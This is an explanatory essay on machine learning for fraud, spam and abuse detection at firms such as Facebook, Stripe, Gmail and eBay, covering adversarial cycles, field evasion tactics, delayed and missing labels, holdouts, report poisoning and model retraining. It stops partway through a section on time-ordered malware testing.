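# Machine Learning Against Fraud and Abuse: Lessons from Long-Running Deployments

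## How a deployed classifier and its attackers interact

Fraud and abuse detection means finding a small number of malicious items, such as payments on stolen cards, spam messages, fake accounts or infected files, among a very large number of legitimate ones. Banks, payment companies, mail providers, social platforms, advertising networks and antivirus makers all do it, and they rely heavily on machine learning, meaning programs that derive their decision rules from past examples. This use of machine learning predates the current interest in AI. When Bolton and Hand reviewed the field in *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002), several research groups had already trained neural networks on credit card data, and HNC Software had developed Falcon, a package that used neural networks to find card fraud.

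Most uses of machine learning have no opponent. People who search the web benefit when search ranking improves, and may even give hints that help, but spammers lose money when a filter improves, so they work to hide the pattern it has to learn. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) drew this contrast in describing the system that its authors and other Facebook engineers built to protect the site. *You Can't Just Turn the Crank* (Freeman, 2018), a talk based on abuse work at LinkedIn and Facebook, listed the practical questions that follow: how to get good examples to learn from, how to keep a model from forgetting old attacks, how to test a new model while adversaries react to it, and how to stop them from learning how the classifier works.

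### From score to action

A classifier here is a program that scores how likely an item is to be malicious. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the item, such as the amount of a payment, the IP address it came from, or the age of the account. Engineers train the classifier on past items labelled "malicious" or "legitimate". Some labels are wrong because, as Bolton and Hand point out, unnoticed fraud is recorded as legitimate and a customer may report a genuine purchase as fraud. A classifier trained on labels can recognise only the kinds of fraud that have happened before, so operators add anomaly detection, which needs no labels and picks out whatever departs most from normal behaviour.

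A classifier's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold above which the system acts. For example, Stripe, which processes card payments for online merchants, gives each payment a score and a risk level. Its *Transaction risk prevention* page lists the levels as high, elevated and normal, plus two for payments that have no usable evaluation. Rules then turn the level into an action. In the default set on Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* page, one rule blocks payments at the highest level and another sends payments at the elevated level to review. Stripe now marks the blocking rule as deprecated. Its newer advice, in *Risk setting and risk controls*, is that merchants choose a general risk setting and let machine-learned controls adjust the thresholds.

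When a Facebook user sent a message in 2011, it entered the system with a few basic features attached. A policy, which is a rule written by an analyst, ran on every message and fetched any further data it needed. One policy that Stein and colleagues print sent a message to the recipient's spam folder if it contained at least one web link, a classifier named "fakers" returned a score above 0.41, and a classifier for bad links returned a score above 0.74. Otherwise, the message went to the inbox. Engineers could build features out of other features, such as the worst spam score among all the web domains in the message, or the number of pages that sender and recipient both liked. When the user was waiting for the result, classification took less than 50 milliseconds.

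The system then stored what it had computed, so each message changed the features available for the next. Simple counters, such as how often anyone had posted a given link in the past hour, updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Richer records about IP addresses and links took 5 to 10 seconds to update, and statistics over a whole day's posts took up to a day. In March 2011 the system ran 25 billion checks a day and 650,000 a second at peak. Its responses included blocking, disabling an account and asking the user to prove who they were. Responses short of blocking, such as a phone check or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), are called friction.

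Once a classifier is in use, the data it receives changes over time. This change, called drift, makes a model trained on older data less accurate. Some drift is innocent. Bolton and Hand note that honest customers slowly change their habits, and at Facebook a site redesign could change what a feature meant and break the model that used it. The rest comes from attackers, who, according to Stein and colleagues, change their behaviour much faster than people change their buying patterns.

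### Why most alarms can be false

Three measures describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Precision depends on the other two measures and on how rare malicious items are, and rarity matters more than most people expect.

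Take 10 million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and a classifier with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,950 | 9,940,050 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 57,950 | 9,942,050 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier catches 8,000 frauds and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so its precision is 8,000 divided by 57,950, or about 14%. Roughly six honest customers run into trouble for every fraud it stops. Written generally, with *b* for the share of items that are malicious, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

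precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

By this formula, raising recall from 80% to 100% would lift precision only to about 17%, while halving the false positive rate would lift it to 24%. For even half of the alarms to be genuine, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one legitimate payment in 1,200. At its current error rates, it would reach 62% precision if 1% of payments were fraudulent.

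Bolton and Hand gave a starker example in 2002. If a detector correctly classifies 99% of legitimate records and 99% of fraudulent ones, but 1 record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 flags are real. The fraud rates in these examples are realistic. Bolton and Hand cite a research group whose card database contained 0.2% fraud, which a conventional detection system had cut to 0.1% before the new classifier received the data. The better the existing defences work, the rarer the remaining fraud is, and the lower the precision of any classifier added after them.

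Raising the threshold flags fewer honest customers but lets more fraud through. In Bolton and Hand's view, a company can make fraud as low as it likes if it is willing to pay for the effort, so in practice the level of fraud is a commercial compromise. The drawbacks of reducing fraud further include more work for investigators and lost goodwill among customers who come under suspicion.

Prevalence is the share of malicious items among all the items that remain after every defence has acted. If the system in the example blocks everything it flags, 2,000 frauds remain among 9,942,050 payments, which is 0.02%, or 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Of these measures, prevalence is the closest to the harm that people suffer. It is a poor measure of how well the classifier works, though, because it also falls when attackers go elsewhere or lose interest.

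### The adversarial cycle

All those percentages describe one moment, with one set of attackers who have not yet reacted. Stein and colleagues describe what happens over time as a four-phase cycle of Attack, Detect, Defense and Mutate.

The attack phase begins when the attacker launches a campaign and ends when the defender first notices it. During this phase, little limits the attacker except their own resources and the site's general rate limits on accounts.

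The Detect phase runs from that first notice until the defender's response takes effect. The name is misleading, since the defender already knows about the attack by then. Malicious messages keep flowing while engineers or automated processes collect examples, train a model and load it onto the servers, so Stein and colleagues count Detect, like Attack, as time the attacker controls.

The defender takes control in the Defense phase, when the response is working but the attacker does not know it yet. The Mutate phase begins when the attacker finds out and looks for a way around the response. The defender stays in control until the attacker launches a changed attack, which starts the cycle again.

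The defender tries to shorten the phases the attacker controls and lengthen the others. User reports and anomaly detection shorten Attack, and faster tools for building and releasing models shorten Detect. Hiding the response from the attacker lengthens Defense, and relying on features that are hard for the attacker to change lengthens Mutate.

Stein and colleagues write that attacks end when they become unprofitable, so the defender does not need to stop every attack. The length of a phase can therefore matter as much as accuracy. In an invented example, a spammer earns $50 for every hour in control and pays $300 to build each new version of the attack. The spammer makes $200 per round with ten hours of control but loses $50 with five, even if the classifier that finally stops each version is no better. Similarly, an attacker gets value from a fake account over its lifetime, so removing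 accounts early lowers the amount worth spending to create them.

One phishing campaign on Facebook illustrates the phases. Phishing tricks people into giving up their passwords, usually through a fake login page. The attacker began with a small set of accounts and sent messages that linked to a phishing page. Some recipients entered their passwords, and the attacker took over their accounts and used them to message more friends. Within a couple of hours the campaign was growing exponentially. Facebook's system detected it in hour 8 and responded at once, then improved the response and returned the stolen accounts to their owners. The volume then fell because the attacker was running out of accounts. Stein and colleagues chart only this campaign and give no typical detection time, so hour 8 may not be typical.

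Their account of an older contest shows how the cycle moves from one kind of feature to another:

1. Phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, over and over, from hijacked accounts to hundreds of the victims' friends. The repeated text and the sheer volume made filtering easy.
2. The phishers broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images, and spread their messages over more of the site's channels.
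3. Facebook turned to features that the wording did not affect: how often recipients marked messages as spam, which IP addresses the messages came from, and the presence of odd obfuscation, which had become a warning sign in itself.
4. The IP features forced the phishers onto botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and worldwide proxy networks, which relay traffic so that it seems to come from elsewhere.

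That attack stopped, though similar ones continued. Facebook's early classifiers for logins to stolen accounts relied on IP addresses and the distance between successive logins, and attackers again responded with proxies and botnets. IP features could not catch malware, because it ran on the victim's own machine. The best signal Facebook found for detecting it was reports from the people who received its messages. Attackers then tried to manipulate the reports, and Facebook began to weigh each reporter's reputation.

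Stein (2011), in *Protecting the Graph*, a talk given the month after the paper appeared, listed the resources on each side. Attackers had far more labour than Facebook, along with botnets and stocks of fake and stolen accounts. Stein also noted how little they paid for their materials: "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" Facebook had data centres, feedback from its users, secrets that it shared with them, and a view of normal behaviour across the whole site that no single attacker could match.

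The cycle also explains why Stein and colleagues rank speed above accuracy. They argue that if an attack touches 1,000 users today and will touch 100,000 tomorrow, a response today with a 2% false positive rate is better than one tomorrow with a 1% rate. Even with a single attack, they say, damage piles up while engineers refine the model, and the attack changes, so the training data go stale. When several attacks are in progress at once, an engineer who spends another day on one classifier also delays the response to the other attacks.

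If the response affects only accounts caught up in the attack, acting early also harms fewer innocent people, since 2% of 1,000 people is 20 and 1% of 100,000 is 1,000. This doesn't hold for a rule that applies to everyone, because a 2% false positive rate across all 25 billion daily checks would mean about 500 million wrong decisions a day. Favouring speed therefore makes sense for narrow responses to fast-growing attacks, largely because hijacked accounts are used to hijack others, while a fraud that grows slowly leaves more time for accuracy.

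New cycles tend to begin when the rewards change. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on anti-abuse work at Google, names two usual triggers, the launch of a new product and a sudden rise in the profit from an existing form of abuse. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, people began to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers without paying, by using stolen cards, hijacking accounts and abusing the free tier. Google had not foreseen this and had no past examples to train on, but its anomaly detection caught the change because a machine's pattern of resource use changes sharply when it starts mining.

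### How field attacks differ from laboratory attacks

Academic research on evading classifiers has mostly assumed a different kind of attacker. It focuses on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a model misclassifies them. The standard way to find such changes uses the model's gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part of the input, such as a pixel in an image, changed slightly. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that helps. Each change is invisible, but together they change the model's classification. Computing the gradient exactly requires full knowledge of the model, while approximating it requires either a copy of the model or a great many queries.

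In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including staff of Meta and the security company Norton, looked for evidence of whether criminals work this way. A search of a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". They then studied a security company's detector, which judges screenshots of web pages with a set of image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might plausibly be adversarial examples. The others did not resemble such attacks and were unlike anything in the training data.

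The phishers used old, simple tricks on the 100 pages. They changed the styling of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the image on 20. Other tricks were leaving out the name or the logo, stretching the logo, putting a pattern behind it, and misspelling a telltale word, as in "Passwrd". The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so a good number of pages combined several. Many of the tricks are meant to stop software from reading text in an image, something phishers have been doing for decades.

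The finding is more limited than its title suggests, because the sample held only pages about which the detector was uncertain. It would have excluded a perfect adversarial example, one that the detector confidently passed as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they cannot tell a computed change from a lucky guess by looking at the result. In slides shown at a conference in February 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated the claim for network intrusion, where it found no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients. It bases that statement on earlier work led by Apruzzese, so it does not add an independent test.

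The economic reasons to expect simple attacks are stronger than the direct evidence for them. Facebook's defence against spam, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The first looks for automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of deep learning model that researchers usually attack. The automation layer stops anyone from sending thousands of test queries in a short time. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and so does not know what to change. In a public exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing the perturbation is easy compared with engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no shared mark for defenders to spot.

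In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same on screen but evaded seven detectors. Computed attacks were open to all of them, since every detector returned a probability for each page submitted, which real phishers seldom get. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair had planned to copy the detectors by querying them, but dropped the idea because queries counted against them, and won through detailed knowledge of HTML. They took until the last of the contest's 42 days, while the person who came third, also without computed attacks, had finished by day 12. Researchers who judge attacks by the number of queries would rank the winners' attack first, but a criminal who pays for labour would prefer the one that came third.

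Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer filled an earlier, invisible copy with the names of many reputable web domains, so that the filter would weigh text the recipient never saw. This change was much larger than a laboratory perturbation, and finding it took curiosity about Gmail but no knowledge of the model. Attackers also search methodically, by trial and error on whatever systems they can access. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against all the antivirus programs, and others that repackage files until nothing detects them, some with a warranty.

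A phisher has to fool a person as well as a program, which limits how far a phishing page can be disguised. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, asked 470 people to judge screenshots of legitimate and phishing pages. Half of them saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had got past a detector. The researchers had made some of these evasive pages and took the others from 100 real ones collected by Apruzzese and colleagues. Three of the four laboratory alterations left the pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing, but added typos gave pages away. People spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the phishers who evaded the detector fooled fewer people, at least among participants who knew they were taking part in a phishing test and were probably more alert than usual.

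A second difference between laboratory and field is the share of pages that are phishing. In the same experiment, the detector that Yuan and colleagues built as a target had 98% recall and a 4% false positive rate, in line with earlier research, on a collection that was half phishing and half legitimate. Its precision on that collection is about 96%, but on a stream in which one page in a thousand is phishing, the formula above gives about 2%. Researchers can still usefully attack or defend such a classifier, but it is too imprecise to block pages on its own.

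The survey in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests this mismatch is common. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images in their evaluations, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion. One in five experimented on a real system.

### Who reports the evidence

Outsiders can rarely inspect a working defence, so most of what is publicly known about deployed systems comes from the companies that run them. Bolton and Hand explained in 2002 that companies keep their data private and often censor their results because detailed descriptions would help criminals, and that many are reluctant to publish fraud figures for fear of alarming customers. Bursztein's list of the systems that protect Gmail includes a reputation system, a linear classifier, a deep learning classifier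 and "a few other secret techniques".

This distorts the record in more than one direction. A company tends to write about the attacks it beat, and it cannot write about attacks that nobody detected. Stein and colleagues say they believe their system helped make Facebook the safest place on the internet for people and their information, but they give no precision, recall or loss figure that would let a reader judge it. Large firms with research staff publish more than small banks and shops, which may face the same criminals with much weaker tools. However, companies have most reason to keep quiet about defences that still work, so the published methods may lag behind the best ones in use. Descriptions of how attackers behaved are probably more trustworthy than claims of success, because a company gains little by making up attacker behaviour. Claims of success deserve most weight where the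 company measured against a holdout, a small random share of traffic on which the defence does not act, or where someone else, such as a central bank or a card network's customers, can count the losses.

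## Learning from late, partial and tampered labels

Companies get the labels for their classifiers from four main sources, and each has its own fault.

Online merchants and payment companies rely mostly on chargebacks for fraud labels. The bank that issued a card starts a chargeback to return money to a cardholder who has disputed a payment. Chargebacks come late because, according to *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), cardholders need time to notice misuse of their card and file a dispute.

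Mail providers and social platforms rely on user reports, but most users seldom report anything and some are spammers themselves. Banks and insurers also employ investigators, but they learn little about most cases because investigators can examine only a small share. An insurer that investigates only claims that resemble past fraud will keep catching known schemes but may never discover new ones. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between detecting fraud and learning about it.

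The last source of labels is the existing defence. A block records only what the old system predicted. If a company used every payment blocked by its rules or old classifier as an example of fraud, it would never run short of examples, but the new classifier would learn to repeat the old system's mistakes.

### Late labels

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long it took to block cards that fraudsters had used in a working card-fraud system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Some frauds raised no suspicion, and the company learned of them only when cardholders reported them, sometimes weeks later.

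Fraudulent and genuine payments get their labels at different speeds. Fraud usually comes to light fairly quickly, but, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out, most genuine payments are labelled genuine only after a fixed period has passed. Suppose that 100 of last week's 100,000 payments were fraudulent and customers have reported 60 of them so far. If the bank treats every unreported payment as genuine, it will measure a fraud rate of 0.06% instead of 0.1% and train its next classifier on 40 frauds marked "legitimate". If it uses only payments with a final label, every example it has from last week will be a fraud. A delay unrelated to the label or the classifier would do less harm. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) concludes that the measured performance is then merely out of date.

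The simple remedy for late labels is to wait for them. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat, a manager at Stripe, described leaving a 60-day buffer for disputes to arrive. A classifier launched at the end of December would have been trained on payments from January through September and tested on payments from October, so the newest of this data would have been two months old at launch.

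Some attacks end before their labels arrive. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and let their system learn only from outcomes at least two weekly cycles old. The eighth week had 235 confirmed frauds, against 38 to 103 in each of the others, and 206 of them belonged to one coordinated attack. A conventional classifier that was retrained periodically caught only 9 percentage points more of the attack than one that was never retrained, because both had learned from data that predated it. A language model that compared each payment with the same customer's recent history caught 38 points more than the classifier without retraining, though it had seen no labelled examples of the attack.

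Companies can estimate the total number of compromised cards before all of them are discovered. If 30% are normally discovered within a day, 30 discovered in the first day suggest about 100 in all. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, warns that this extrapolation fails if customers start reporting faster or more slowly, or if the frauds discovered early differ from the rest.

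A card's later payments also help show whether an earlier one was fraudulent. Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 90% of the compromised accounts had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud. A first purchase abroad looks suspicious by itself, but much less so when the next three are in the same city. On a dataset of over 30 million payments, a neural network that used payments from both before and after a suspect one did better than a similar network that used only the earlier ones. The first network can't stop the first fraud, but it can help investigators decide which cards to check first.

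### Missing labels

Some labels never arrive. Manapat's talk describes a classifier that blocks every payment scoring above 50. A year after launch, engineers train a replacement with the same method, features and amount of data, but it performs much worse in testing and then in production.

Manapat acknowledged that fraudsters adapt, but did not think this explained so large a drop. The first classifier had blocked a great deal of fraud, and nobody disputes a blocked payment, because no money has moved. That fraud was therefore missing from both the next year's training data and the test data. The frauds that remained in the test data were the ones the first classifier had failed to catch.

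A company's first classifier might learn that foreign cards used through a proxy are nearly always stolen, and block almost all of them. The few payments it allows have other points in their favour, such as a long history with the merchant, and most are honest. Next year's classifier, trained on those few, learns that proxies are harmless. When it replaces the first, the company loses its defence against proxies, even though the fraudsters haven't changed their behaviour. In the abstract of another talk with the same title, Manapat described the general problem as a bias towards the "residual fraud" that the current model misses.

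*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers lending, bail and admissions, where the outcome is also known only for accepted people. It proves that repeatedly retraining on accepted cases alone can end with a model arbitrarily far from the right one, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

Blocked payments, which have no labels, can outnumber the approved payments that do. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used eBay payments from February 2026. About 2.06 million were approved and labelled and 3.91 million were blocked, so nearly two thirds of the examples had no known outcome.

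Missing labels also hide wrongly blocked payments more than missed fraud. Tan and colleagues note that missed fraud eventually shows up in the records, whereas blocking a legitimate payment prevents the company from seeing its outcome. Unless the customer complains, the company never learns of the mistake. Similarly, once a blocking rule is in force, it removes the evidence that would show whether the company still needs it.

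### Letting some flagged payments through

Manapat described a holdout as the remedy. In the simplest version, the system lets each payment the classifier flags go ahead with a probability of 5%. The company then waits for disputes, as it does for any other payment.

Suppose the classifier flags 10,000 payments. The system releases a random 500 of them and blocks the rest, and 300 of the 500 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so about 6,000 of the flagged payments are fraudulent and the classifier's precision is about 60%. If another 2,000 frauds turn up among the payments that the classifier did not flag, total fraud is about 8,000 and recall is about 75%.

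Releasing the 500 payments let through 300 frauds that the company could have stopped. At an average loss of $100, they cost $30,000, though the 200 honest customers in the sample got to complete their purchases. The estimated precision of 60% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the true precision is probably between 56% and 64%. Halving that margin would require releasing 2,000 payments, including about 1,200 frauds.

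The same weights correct the training data. Each released payment gets a weight of 20, which has the same effect as including 20 copies of it. Payments that the classifier did not flag get a weight of 1, and blocked payments are left out. The weighted data then resemble the traffic the company would have seen if it had blocked nothing. Engineers also need to weight the test data this way.

A flat 5% release rate wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud and the company learns little from releasing it. Manapat's improved version releases many payments that score just above the threshold, where the classifier is least certain, and very few at the top. It weights each released payment by one divided by its probability of release. A payment with a 20% chance of release enters the data one time in five and counts as five when it does, so on average it counts once.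 The system has to record the probability for every payment, along with the score, the original decision and the action it actually took.

Manapat worked through an example with four payments that went ahead:

| Score | Probability of release | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

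With a threshold of 50, the flagged payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. All the fraud together has a weight of 6, so recall is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%. Lowering it to 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall. Four payments are far too few for reliable estimates, but the calculation is the same with millions. The company can use one set of records to compare any number of thresholds and candidate classifiers, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares two.

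Manapat also reported that Stripe's precision and recall figures, tracked over a rolling 90 days, fluctuated because some payments had very large weights. If the system releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment counts as 10,000, and the estimate jumps when that payment enters or leaves the window. Releasing a larger share of high-scoring payments avoids this but lets more fraud through.

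Payments also come in groups, because a fraudster whose card fails will try again. These retries violate the statistical assumption that the system's decisions concern independent events. If the system drew a new random number for each attempt, a fraudster with a 5% chance of release each time would also have a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through in ten attempts. Manapat's solution is to release or block each checkout session as a whole.

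If some payments have no chance of release, perhaps because a fixed rule always blocks them, no choice of weights can make the released payments represent them. Released payments also take as long as any others to get their labels, so a holdout does not reduce the delay. Manapat's figures are made up for teaching, and the talk does not measure how much Stripe's later classifiers gained. The case for holdouts rests mainly on the statistics, which are sound, and the idea had already spread through advertising. Stripe adapted it from research at Microsoft and Facebook on ad ranking, where nobody can click on an ad that the system never showed.

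### Guessing the missing outcomes

A company that doesn't want to pay for a holdout can try to infer what would have happened to the payments it blocked. Credit scorers, who never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, call this reject inference.

At eBay, Qu and colleagues trained a program to pass or block payments by rewarding it for good decisions. On approved payments, the reward depended on whether a chargeback followed. Blocked payments had no such outcome, so the researchers asked a language model to write a formula for the reward. They offered it 14 pieces of evidence, including the scores of the older models that had led to the blocks. Its final formula used two, the score from eBay's newest classifier and the type of buyer. The formula rewarded the program for blocking payments that scored above a threshold and passing those that scored below it. The threshold was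 0.45 for the riskiest buyers and 0.70 for low-risk ones.

They tested the new program on payments from April to July 2026 and weighted precision and recall by dollar value. At 80% recall, it reached a precision of 55%, against 50% for a version that learned only from approved payments and 47% for eBay's existing model. The new program beat the approved-only version in all four months at 80% recall, but trailed it in three of them at 90%.

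A more basic concern is that another classifier's score stands in for the label on blocked payments. Qu and colleagues say that nearly all supervised fraud models learn only from approved payments. If that classifier did too, the program will inherit its blind spots. Their test cannot show whether the guesses about blocked payments were right, because it relies on chargebacks, which blocked payments don't have.

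Tan and colleagues made a more modest assumption. Their system gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5 and blocks levels 4 and 5. To decide which level-4 payments it could safely release, they looked at level-3 payments, which had gone through and had known outcomes. If a certain kind of payment was nearly always legitimate at level 3, they assumed it was mostly legitimate at level 4 too. This assumption is plausible near the threshold and weaker further away. A small holdout would be a good way to check it.

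### False reports

User reports have the same gaps. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's defences, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen pointed out that users correct the filter only when it is wrong, and many never bother. When a new spam campaign gets past the filter and fewer than half of its recipients report it, the unreported copies can enter the training data as examples of good mail. Legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam is even harder to learn about, since many people hardly ever open their spam folder.

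Spammers exploit that shortage. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) studied a large mail provider whose users sent about 1.5 million "this is spam" reports a day and only 30,000 "this is not spam" reports. Someone with 30,000 accounts, each reporting once a day, could double the number of "not spam" reports. This was worth doing because mail providers use these votes to judge senders. Gmail, for instance, kept a running reputation for each sending address and domain, based partly on users' votes, and sent mail from the worst of them straight to spam.

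Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found that spammers were using bots and hijacked accounts at a large webmail provider to vote "not spam" on their own messages, so the addresses that sent them could keep sending for longer. From four months of votes, the researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that were probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Their method caught nearly ten times as many accounts as earlier techniques for finding bots that send spam from hijacked accounts.

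Attacks that corrupt the data a model learns from are called data poisoning. Bursztein reported that the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to poison Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them affected the filter.

Bursztein first recommends limiting how much any one user or IP address can contribute to the training data, either with a cap or by giving each further report from the same person less weight. Before releasing a retrained classifier, engineers should also run it silently alongside the old one on the same traffic, look for unexpected differences, and confirm that it correctly classifies a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages.

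A cap is of little use against somebody with thousands of accounts, so providers also track how reliable each reporter has been. In Zheleva and colleagues' version, each user has a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. When the user is among the first to report something that the community later confirms as spam, the score rises by α(1 − *t*), at most once per period. Each time the user marks confirmed spam as "not spam", the score falls by β*t*. With a small α and a large β, users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. A message counts as spam when the trust scores of its reporters add up to more than a set threshold, counting only reporters above a minimum level of trust.

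With α = 0.1, β = 0.5, daily periods and a minimum trust of 0.8, a new account needs 16 days of perfect reporting before its votes count. One false vote then halves its trust to 0.4, and it needs 11 more days of perfect reporting to regain the minimum. If the threshold for a message is 40, an attacker needs 50 such accounts at the minimum trust to sway one decision.

Zheleva and colleagues tested the system offline on 30 days of real reports. They treated this data as free of attackers and simulated attackers separately. They concluded that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless one person controls most of the provider's accounts. They also found that spammers can exploit a simple scheme that rewards whoever reports a message first, because they know when their own campaigns begin and can always be first. Picking the winners at random from the early reporters would make this harder.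 Hijacked accounts are harder to deal with, because an account stolen from a careful reporter keeps the trust that reporter earned.

False reports can also hurt legitimate people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to push CNN's app down the app store rankings. Bursztein advises companies never to penalize anyone based on reports alone. He also advises them not to assume that whoever benefits from abuse is behind it, because attackers sometimes buy fake likes for innocent people's posts, either to hide their own posts or to get those people punished.

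### Monitoring without labels

While they wait for labels, companies check whether the features of incoming payments have changed, whether the classifier's scores have moved, and whether the classifier has become less certain. Some tools also estimate accuracy from the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives ten payments a 90% chance of being fraud, the tool estimates that nine of them are. This works only while the probabilities are accurate, and drift can make them inaccurate.

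Solozobov tested how much such monitoring can miss, using a public dataset of 590,540 online card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, split into six 30-day windows. A simple classifier was trained on the first window, and three kinds of monitor, which tracked scores, features and uncertainty, were run on the other five. Solozobov then added artificial drift. The monitors detected it in all five windows when random noise altered three of the features, whether or not the labels also changed. They detected it in none when only the labels changed. In the last window, Solozobov's overall health score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.294 with or without the label-only drift. The same score calculated from the true labels was 0.167 without the drift and 0.008 with it.

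The relationship between the features and fraud had changed, and that can be detected only with labels. Everything the monitors measured was calculated from the features, directly or through the classifier's scores, and the same features always give the same result, so even better monitors of this kind would not have detected the change.

For that reason, the zero is more a demonstration than a discovery. Solozobov created the drift by relabelling frauds as legitimate, so the monitors received exactly the same numbers as before. The relabelling also made fraud look rarer, whereas a real attacker who learns to imitate honest customers makes fraud more common. The classifier was deliberately simple, and the study tested only three of the seven monitor types it describes. One of the untested types compares the decisions of several models, and might do better when an attack affects those models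 differently.

Real attacks usually change the features at least slightly, and Coinbase's burst of fraud was visible in customers' payment histories before any labels arrived. But fraud is such a small part of traffic that even a visible change can be hard to detect. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and the number of frauds doubles, only about one payment in a thousand is different, and ordinary shifts in honest customers' shopping can easily be larger than that. Solozobov recommends checking true outcomes regularly, at intervals shorter than the longest undetected failure the company could tolerate. Investigators can provide some of those outcomes quickly if they examine a random sample of payments as well as the suspicious ones.

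## How often models need retraining

Since monitoring without labels can miss important drift, companies retrain their classifiers on newly labelled examples. How often they should do so depends on how fast a classifier gets worse without retraining and how much of the lost performance retraining recovers. Malware researchers have measured both in detail because they have large collections of dated files. Evidence from payment systems is scarcer, but one study covers more than 75 million payments.

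### Testing in the right order

A test of how a model decays has to keep events in chronological order, but many published tests have not done so. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this matters, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The labels came from VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. An app counted as malicious if at least four programs flagged it and as legitimate if none did.

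They retested two well-known classifiers. DREBIN uses properties of an app's code and settings, such as the permissions it requests, and MaMaDroid uses the pattern in which parts of the app call Android's functions. The researchers compared them by F1 score, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R* and is high only when both are high.

Researchers usually test a classifier by shuffling all the apps, splitting them into ten parts, and testing it on each part after training it on the other nine. DREBIN scored 0.91 this way and MaMaDroid 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

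Shuffling had let the classifiers train on programs newer than some of those they were tested on. Malware comes in families of related programs, and a shuffled training set is likely to contain a member of every family in the test set, including families that appeared only in 2016. In the time-ordered test, DREBIN's precision averaged 0.75 over the two years, but its recall averaged 0.48, so it missed about half of the malware.

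Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. The legitimate and malicious examples in each test period come from the same dates.
3. The share of malicious examples in the test matches the share in real use.

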